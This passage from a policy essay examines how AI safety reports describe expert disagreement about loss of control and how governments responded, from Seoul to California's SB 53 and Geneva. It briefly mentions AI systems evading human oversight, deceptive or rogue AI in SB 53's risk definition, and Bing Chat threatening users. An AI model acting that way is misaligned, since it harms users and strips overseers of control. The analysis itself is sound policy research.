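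Reports may be able to reduce even this small effect by presenting uncertainty as something the experts agree on. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, by van der Bles and colleagues, describes research on whether aluminium is linked to Alzheimer's disease. People trusted the experts less when half said that studies showed a link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. An AI panel could unanimously state that there is no reliable way to estimate the chance of losing control, and then describe the competing estimates. Both statements would be true, since the typical forecaster is unsure and also disagrees with colleagues. But a panel that made only the first statement would leave out the views of people who are confident that the risk is high or negligible.

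A gap in knowledge is also hard to distinguish from a conflict between experts. In one study of cancer news, people's trust in the medical profession rose when scientists from outside the research team pointed out the research's limitations. Van der Bles and her colleagues class this as expert disagreement, but Gustafson and Rice appear to class it as a gap in knowledge. That would help explain why Gustafson and Rice found no case in which conflict had a positive effect.

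Readers' existing opinions can affect their response more than the wording does. In one experiment in the 2020 review, a description of scientific disagreement about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected people to dislike uncertainty most when it qualified evidence they already agreed with. A minister who already fears AI may therefore resent caveats that a colleague who doubts the risks would welcome.

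Admitting uncertainty can limit the loss of trust when a finding turns out to be wrong. For *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues gave 800 people an invented statement from a health authority that a COVID-19 vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. When participants later learned that the evidence had changed, the authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result from another team. After a vaccine proved less effective than expected, a government representative lost less trust if they had been open about uncertainty. AI reports should benefit from such openness more than most because their findings go out of date quickly.

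### What people understand by "likely"

Vague words make people feel more uncertain than numbers do. In the experiments that van der Bles and colleagues pooled in 2020, an explicit verbal statement of uncertainty increased perceived uncertainty (d = 0.88) about twice as much as a numerical range did. So reporting only that opinion "varies greatly" may leave readers with a stronger impression of ignorance than printing the estimates would, at least if the estimates are reasonably close together.

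The IPCC gives words such as "likely" fixed probability ranges to avoid vagueness, but readers do not reliably apply those ranges. David Budescu, Han-Hui Por and others tested this with people in 24 countries in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Participants tended to interpret the words as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The error was smaller when the numerical range appeared beside each word.

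This kind of error leads readers to overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel writes "very unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and a minister takes it to mean 25%. The minister will overestimate the expected loss fivefold. If the panel writes "very likely" to mean 95% and the minister takes it to mean 75%, the minister will think there is a one in four chance of escaping a harm that the panel considers nearly certain. For a catastrophe that many experts put below 1%, a word without a number could easily cause more alarm than any of them intended.

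AI reports are more prone to this problem than IPCC reports, because their readers have no key that defines terms such as "modest-likelihood". Printing a probability beside each such term would be an easy improvement, provided the experts had given one.

Policymakers can still make mistakes when probabilities are expressed as numbers. The Paris interviewers used a scale that combined the IPCC's words with its numbers, yet only 18% of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, and the researchers had to rescale the rest. Doctors, lawyers and options traders have made similar mistakes in other studies. A report that gives ministers several sets of probabilities should therefore do the arithmetic for them and explain what the results imply.

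### Telling people how many experts agree

Climate researchers have most often tested the message that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. For *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), researchers recruited 10,527 people online and randomly assigned them to read this message, a longer version, or a control text. The 97% message had these effects compared with the control:

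| Outcome | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

People learned the fact but hardly changed their minds about what governments should do. The uncertainty range for the effect on those policy views is −0.03 to 0.08, so it could be zero. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, which combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food, has similar results. One exposure to a consensus message shifted people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 0.55 standard deviations and their own beliefs by about 0.12.

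Critics see such small effects on policy as a reason to stop relying on consensus messages. They also suspect that some participants just repeat the 97% figure they have read, or give the answer they think the researcher wants. A more recent paper, *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand*, defends the messages against that charge, arguing that they do correct misperceptions.

Supporters reply that a short message costs almost nothing and can reach millions of people, so even a small effect may be useful. They also argue that learning about the consensus changes people's beliefs, which then gradually increases their support for action. The 27-country experiment did not test that sequence. Its participants were also unusual, since 68% had a degree and on average they already thought that 85% of scientists agreed. People who had known less about the consensus learned more from the message.

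This is modest support for reporting agreed findings. Defenders of the IPCC mostly expect agreement to influence governments through negotiation and shared responsibility, and a survey of the public cannot test that. But a unanimous warning about AI probably would not by itself make voters demand action.

The same experiments offer some support for describing a range of views, as long as the report includes numbers. People estimated agreement more accurately because the message included the share of scientists who held the view. If an AI report gave the share of surveyed researchers who hold each view, readers might well remember that too.

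However, when experts are divided, a report cannot cite a figure as high as 97%. In the 27-country experiment, adding to the message that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis had no further effect on worry or support for action. The researchers suggest that people had already guessed the figure about right, or that 88% was too low to impress them. In an older experiment that Gustafson and Rice review, people read that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Higher agreement increased support among people who trusted scientists and reduced it among those who did not, perhaps because they suspected collusion.

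Numbers can also protect readers from false balance. In another experiment in that review, people who read about the supposed dispute over vaccines and autism thought scientists were more certain and less divided when they were also told where most of the evidence lay. Without such information, a misleading message can do harm. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes an experiment with 755 people in which climate misinformation lowered their estimates of scientific agreement and their belief that humans are causing climate change. This supports the worry that companies could exploit a list of opposing views.

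### Experiments about AI

There seems to be no published experiment in which some officials read an agreed statement from AI experts about loss of control and others read a range of expert views. Researchers have seldom studied officials' opinions of AI. The survey *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that political elites have received less attention than the public or AI experts. In the few relevant experiments, researchers studied other audiences or examined other questions.

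*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of consensus, though it concerns AI's benefits. It reports two experiments with messages stating that scientists agreed about beneficial uses of AI. The messages made people think there was more agreement among scientists, which improved their beliefs about AI and made them more hopeful, and these changes increased support for AI research. The effect on support was therefore indirect, as supporters of climate consensus messages would expect. A panel could probably win some support by claiming a consensus whether or not one existed, so the claim needs to be accurate.

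AI Impacts, the group behind the large survey of researchers, came closer to testing disagreement. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an automated summary, describes answers from about 570 members of the public. When people saw arguments for AI risk together with counterarguments, they lowered their estimates of existential risk more often than they raised them. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3%. The answers depended on whether people used a text box, a slider or buttons, so an effect this small deserves little weight. If the effect is real, a report that includes the sceptics' arguments will cause less alarm than one that leaves them out, and whether that is good depends on how strong those arguments are.

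Newcomers may be more likely than experts to change their views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who answered the same questions before and after an event at Harvard. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. The group included very few self-described experts, and those who changed their estimates all lowered them. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical. Afterwards, 96% agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll.

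This fits the climate research, in which people who had not seen a message before learned the most from it. A minister new to AI may therefore respond more to a report than the Paris negotiators did, most of whom arrived with firm opinions about warming. A report's wording would then matter more, because readers would be less likely to resist a one-sided summary. Readers will probably become less receptive as governments adopt national positions on AI and send people to defend them.

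A warning about catastrophe may also reach fewer people than its writers hope. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. The study aimed to mobilise the public, which is not an assessment report's task, and it did not vary what experts were said to believe. Still, the result suggests that readers may ignore an extreme risk for reasons other than expert disagreement.

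Low trust in AI scientists is another obstacle to applying the climate results. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys of thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025, in which AI scientists were the least trusted of the groups compared. In the experiment on environmental policy, higher agreement made distrustful people less supportive, and a unanimous statement from AI scientists could have the same effect on part of the public. Those readers might find an open account of the scientists' disagreements more honest, but nobody has shown that they would.

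Researchers could settle much of this with one experiment. They could give officials the same evidence on loss of control in one of four forms: an agreed warning, an unquantified account of two camps, a chart of every expert's estimate, or that chart with the experts' reasons. They could then ask the officials how many experts they think hold each view, how large they think the risk is, and which policies they would fund. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026), a project registered that April, is a useful model. Its researchers plan to compare 20 messages in one large American sample and to question some participants again a week later. An AI version would be harder to run because ministers have less time than survey volunteers, but the Paris researchers were able to interview 217 policymakers during a climate summit.

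## What governments did with the reports

Journalists covered the interim International AI Safety Report of May 2024 largely as a story about disagreement. Computer Weekly's headline was *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. Landi (2024), in *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*, reported in the *Independent* that experts did not all agree on how AI would develop or how likely people were to lose control of it. Supporters of agreed findings fear that ministers find it easier to ignore experts who disagree. If they are right, ministers were likely to ignore this report.

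### From Seoul to New Delhi

At least on paper, governments did not wait for experts to agree. Five days after Landi's article, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed a statement at the AI summit in Seoul. They promised to identify thresholds at which an AI system's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they also recognised that a system able or inclined to evade human oversight could pose severe risks. The interim report had just described three camps of experts who disagreed on that subject.

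A promise to look for thresholds is easy to make, though, and diplomats had probably drafted most of the statement before the report came out. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that Bengio's work would play a "substantial role" in the discussions, but she had commissioned it. China did not sign the ministers' statement, although Chinese experts had worked on the report.

Governments also tried to reduce the uncertainty. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, lists steps they might take together, such as sharing information about models and building tests.

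Bengio's first full report described disagreement in much the same way, but the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, sidelined discussion of AI's risks, according to Down To Earth's *India, China, over 50 other countries sign declaration*. More than 50 countries signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. British officials complained that the statement did too little about national security.

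Neither government blamed disagreement among experts. The Straits Times attributes the neglect of risk chiefly to American pressure, and adds that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to promote French AI companies. Between the Seoul and Paris summits, Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden and revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. Lawfare describes a similar shift at the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, whose leaders talked less about safety and more about prosperity.

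By February 2026, Bengio and his colleagues had dropped the split over loss of control from their summary. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the official press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, quotes two ministers. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the report gave governments the evidence to make the right decisions. Ashwini Vaishnaw, whose government was about to host the summit in New Delhi, highlighted practical methods such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. He also called the world's risk management "still immature" and wanted governments to close the gaps in evidence "alongside innovation". Neither minister announced a policy. Bengio seemed to expect more of them, judging by the headline of Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), which quotes him as saying the ball is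 in policymakers' hands.

### The American refusal

Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, did not answer journalists' questions, and nobody in the administration gave a reason. Officials may have disliked the content. They may also have been avoiding international commitments in general, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization weeks earlier.

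The description of expert disagreement is unlikely to be why the American government did not back the later edition. The government had backed the 2025 edition, which described the split over loss of control in its summary, and the later edition moved that description to the body of the report.

The refusal also had little practical effect. Twenty-nine nations still nominated members of the advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Governments cannot veto the text, so a government that withdrew could not stop publication. Under the IPCC's rules, by contrast, a government as powerful as the United States could have delayed the summary until the authors softened it.

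### The UN report in Geneva

The UN panel's report of July 2026, which does not mention the split over loss of control, drew different headlines. Moon's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (2026) and Stanciuc's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (2026) both led with the speed of AI. allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026) led with the danger. Bengio had used that phrase at the launch, when he said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

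UN officials presented the report as a reason to act. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), António Guterres said the consequences of waiting were getting worse. UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called the realities described in the report "impossible to set aside".

Governments met in Geneva five days later for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The available accounts record no firm commitments on loss of control. According to Zhang (2026), in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, the meeting ended with a call for an inclusive, beneficial and collaborative system of AI governance, which almost any government could support. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report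 that the American delegate, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

Many governments had priorities other than safety before they saw the report. During six months of consultations, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. A country with few computers and no AI companies may reasonably care more about getting access to AI than about controlling it, even if experts agree on the risks.

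The report may still have widened the discussion. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private meeting on 23 July at which several participants were fairly positive about Geneva. These participants thought the panel had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the dialogue abstract and the way forward unclear. The speakers are anonymous, so readers cannot check their experience or interests.

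Critics of the report mostly questioned the panel's independence. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues did so in Tech Policy Press the day after the dialogue ended, and Ahmed followed in September with his article on the donors' links to AI companies. The panel drew both criticisms despite broad agreement among 40 members.

### From a veto to a law in California

California is a better test because Governor Gavin Newsom considered two AI safety bills a year apart, and an international report was published between them. In September 2024 he vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, which would have required companies to adopt safety protocols before training the most expensive models.

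Opponents of the bill said there was too little evidence to justify it. In an open letter, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind the bill was meant to prevent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the letter along with similar statements. In his veto message, Newsom objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in *SB 53*, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection).

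These passages are about missing evidence, which is a slightly different complaint from expert disagreement. A panel could not have resolved this complaint by agreeing on a text, because Lofgren could have quoted a sentence that every expert accepted, such as "there is limited evidence on loss of control", instead.

Newsom then asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should govern advanced AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) relies heavily on the 2025 International AI Safety Report for its account of the science. *The California Report* praises the international report for acknowledging where experts disagree as well as where they agree. It then says that experts "disagree on the probability of these risks" but that California will nonetheless need ways to govern AI.

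Their reasoning starts from the evidence dilemma, which they quote at length. Since the evidence on some severe risks is inconclusive, they recommend policies that would produce better evidence, such as requiring companies to publish safety information, giving outside researchers access to models and collecting reports of incidents. Someone who thinks loss of control is implausible can support these policies almost as easily as someone who expects it, because each should expect the new evidence to support their view.

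The California report misstated one end of the range of expert views. In the 2025 International AI Safety Report, the most worried experts thought that AI could harm whole societies within the next few years. In the California report, this became "the next few months". The change may be a simple slip, but it makes the worried experts sound much more extreme, and a legislator who read only the state's report would not notice it. A printed table of estimates might have been harder to misquote.

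Legislators used the California report to write a second bill, SB 53, whose opening findings cite the working group that wrote the report, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes a supporter who took the report to mean that policymakers "must act with haste".

In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared an analysis of the amended bill for its members. The analysis cites the International AI Safety Report repeatedly, quotes it on the evidence dilemma, and states that the risk from rogue or deceptive AI is "the subject of considerable disagreement among experts". The bill nevertheless includes that risk in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user and thereby contributes to more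 than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a loss of control that kills or injures someone, normally within 15 days.

Newsom signed SB 53 that month. California's government had read that experts disagreed about loss of control and still passed a law addressing it, which is the clearest counterexample to the claim that reporting disagreement leads to inaction.

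The law is much weaker than the one he vetoed. It requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks but does not set a standard they have to meet. Before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee says these and other changes were meant to address the concerns of opponents, who included business groups. It does not mention the scientific dispute as a reason. Still, legislators might have found it easier to defend stricter rules if experts had agreed that the danger was serious. The case shows that a government can require disclosure while experts disagree, but not whether it would restrict AI systems on the same evidence.

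### What other lawmakers borrowed

Other states followed with similar laws. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California had dropped a similar requirement. It is harder to establish whether legislators in either New York or Illinois relied on the international reports. Tanner and colleagues record that New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, so at least some of the reports' influence could have come through California.

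Participants at the July meeting also said that Chinese AI law uses the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. If so, China and California both adopted the report's way of sorting risks, which they could do without its authors agreeing on how likely each risk was. Lawmakers adopted its concept of the evidence dilemma in the same way. At least in the documents where they cite the report, lawmakers seem to have found its concepts more useful than its account of which experts hold which views.

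The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, shows how hard it can be to trace a report's influence. The code explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, loss of control is one of four risks that companies have to manage by default. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept that they will often need state-of-the-art safety measures "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by less advanced means. Under that rule, doubt about a risk is a reason for stronger precautions, so a company could not avoid them by pointing out that experts disagree.

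The code's drafters knew the International AI Safety Report well, since Bengio, who chaired it, was one of them. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) names him, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald as the chairs who drafted the safety and security chapter. Schaake told Computer Weekly in May 2024 that leaders needed to act even though much remained unclear. But the European Parliament had passed the AI Act two months before the interim report appeared. The Act already required companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission counts loss of control among them, as ASIS's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* reports. Bengio may have influenced the code more as a drafter than as the report's chair.

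### Evidence and delay

Casper and his co-authors think that people who ask for firm evidence before regulating AI can end up preventing governments from getting it. They first argue that the existing evidence has gaps. Companies disclose what is in their interest. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing an account of what went wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many of them have taken money from the industry. There is also no record of events that have never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded, which made it easier for engineers to discount the warnings.

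Casper and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI systems, for instance by banning a use, while process rules limit how they do it, for instance by making them register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 process measures and count how many each government had adopted by February 2025. The EU had adopted nine in full, while the United States had only one, a national AI safety institute.

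They add that the tobacco and oil industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. A 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. Those ties don't refute the article, but readers should know about them.

The 17 authors can reasonably reply that they wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", which would not necessarily include a duty to report accidents. The evidence dilemma implies that an early ban could turn out to be useless and still be hard to repeal. The investor Martin Casado has argued that governments should first find out what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Bommasani and his colleagues in California also recommend that policymakers focus on added risk, but they treat the lack of evidence about it as a reason to collect more.

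Critics of process rules can object that paperwork is a burden and that reporting duties may lead to harsher laws later. Casper and colleagues answer that the biggest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the reports lead to harsher laws, it will be because lawmakers found the evidence in them persuasive. The second answer is convincing. The first is less convincing for smaller companies, although a high revenue threshold like California's spares them most of the burden.

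In practice the two sides are close, and the people who asked for evidence were not always stalling. Bommasani lists a 2025 article in *Science*, "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy", whose 20 authors include him and all three leaders of the California study. Yet the California study recommended the kind of evidence-gathering rules that Casper and colleagues want, and SB 53 contains at least five of their 15 measures, including whistleblower protections and incident reports.

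The amount of evidence needed to justify a substantive rule, such as a limit on releasing a model, is still disputed. Process rules postpone that question, which is safe only if the first serious incident is survivable. Unless a report states what evidence would change the experts' assessment, "more research is needed" can remain true indefinitely. Stating it would let a government decide in advance what to do if that evidence arrived.

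### How governments treated the IPCC's findings

Supporters of agreed findings can point to climate change as a better-known success. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that it shows how a trusted scientific body can spur collective action.

Governments signed the climate convention in 1992, two years after the IPCC's first report and before scientists had settled whether people were warming the climate. Article 3 states that, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason for postponing" measures to prevent it. That is close to what Casper and his colleagues want for AI. But the convention did not bind any country to a specific emissions cut, so governments were agreeing to something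 fairly undemanding, as they did in Seoul.

Agreed findings did not stop people from citing disagreement as a reason to wait. In 1990, the year several hundred scientists agreed on the IPCC's first report, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that there was "major disagreement" about global warming and that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and his co-authors print this alongside a passage from Lofgren's letter on AI and invite readers to guess which is which.

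The 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming had the authority of line-by-line approval by governments, but the American government declared that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Four governments, including the American one, refused to let that year's climate conference "welcome" the report, so the conference welcomed only its "timely completion". The report had found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall steeply by 2030, but emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2018.

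Ministers can ignore an agreed finding when acting on it would be expensive. Approval may still have been useful, since governments might have done even less without it, but the climate record can't show that. Based on that record, an AI panel should not expect a negotiated text to produce action by itself.

### Why the record cannot isolate the effect of wording

| Occasion | How the report treated disagreement about loss of control | What happened | What else influenced it |
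|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Three camps, described in the summary | 27 countries and the EU promised to develop risk thresholds | The Biden administration supported safety rules |
| Paris, February 2025 | Wide disagreement, described in the summary | The summit sidelined risk, and the United States and Britain did not sign its statement | Trump had just taken office, and France was promoting its AI industry |
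| California, September 2025 | The same edition as in Paris | The state required large developers to disclose how they manage severe risks | Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, and legislators had narrowed the new one |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Disagreement only in the body of the report | The United States declined to back the report | The United States was leaving other international bodies |
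| Geneva, July 2026 | No mention | The dialogue ended with a general call for cooperation | Governments ranked capacity-building above safety |

In the table, governments did more when a report was more open about disagreement, but the politics changed along with the wording, so openness may not be the reason. The most open report reached governments when the American administration was sympathetic, and the UN panel's warning reached them when the administration was not. Paris and California are the most informative comparison, because the same edition met opposite receptions there within eight months, a difference its wording cannot explain.

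Industry was also gaining influence. In June 2026, France invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7. The same month, Trump signed an order that rules out compulsory licensing and lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. That summer the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. Tanner and colleagues describe all of these decisions. A differently worded report would probably not have changed any of them.

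Rivalry between the United States and China also divided governments. In July, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish a Chinese-led AI organisation, while the United States was recruiting partners for its own group on chips and AI supply chains. Some participants at the July meeting feared the two projects would split the discussion of AI into two blocs. A government in either bloc may judge a report partly by which countries' experts wrote it.

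Action is also easier to trace than inaction. When legislators use a report, they cite it, and researchers can find the citation, but a minister who reads that experts disagree and quietly drops a proposal leaves no such record. So although there is no clear case of a government citing disagreement among AI experts as its reason to wait, this is weaker evidence than it looks that such disagreement hasn't caused delay.

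Governments can take up loss of control without a report that settles how likely it is. Experts had not reached a consensus on that when Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The presidents may have been thinking of the incidents at OpenAI that summer, or mainly of weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained such an agreement.
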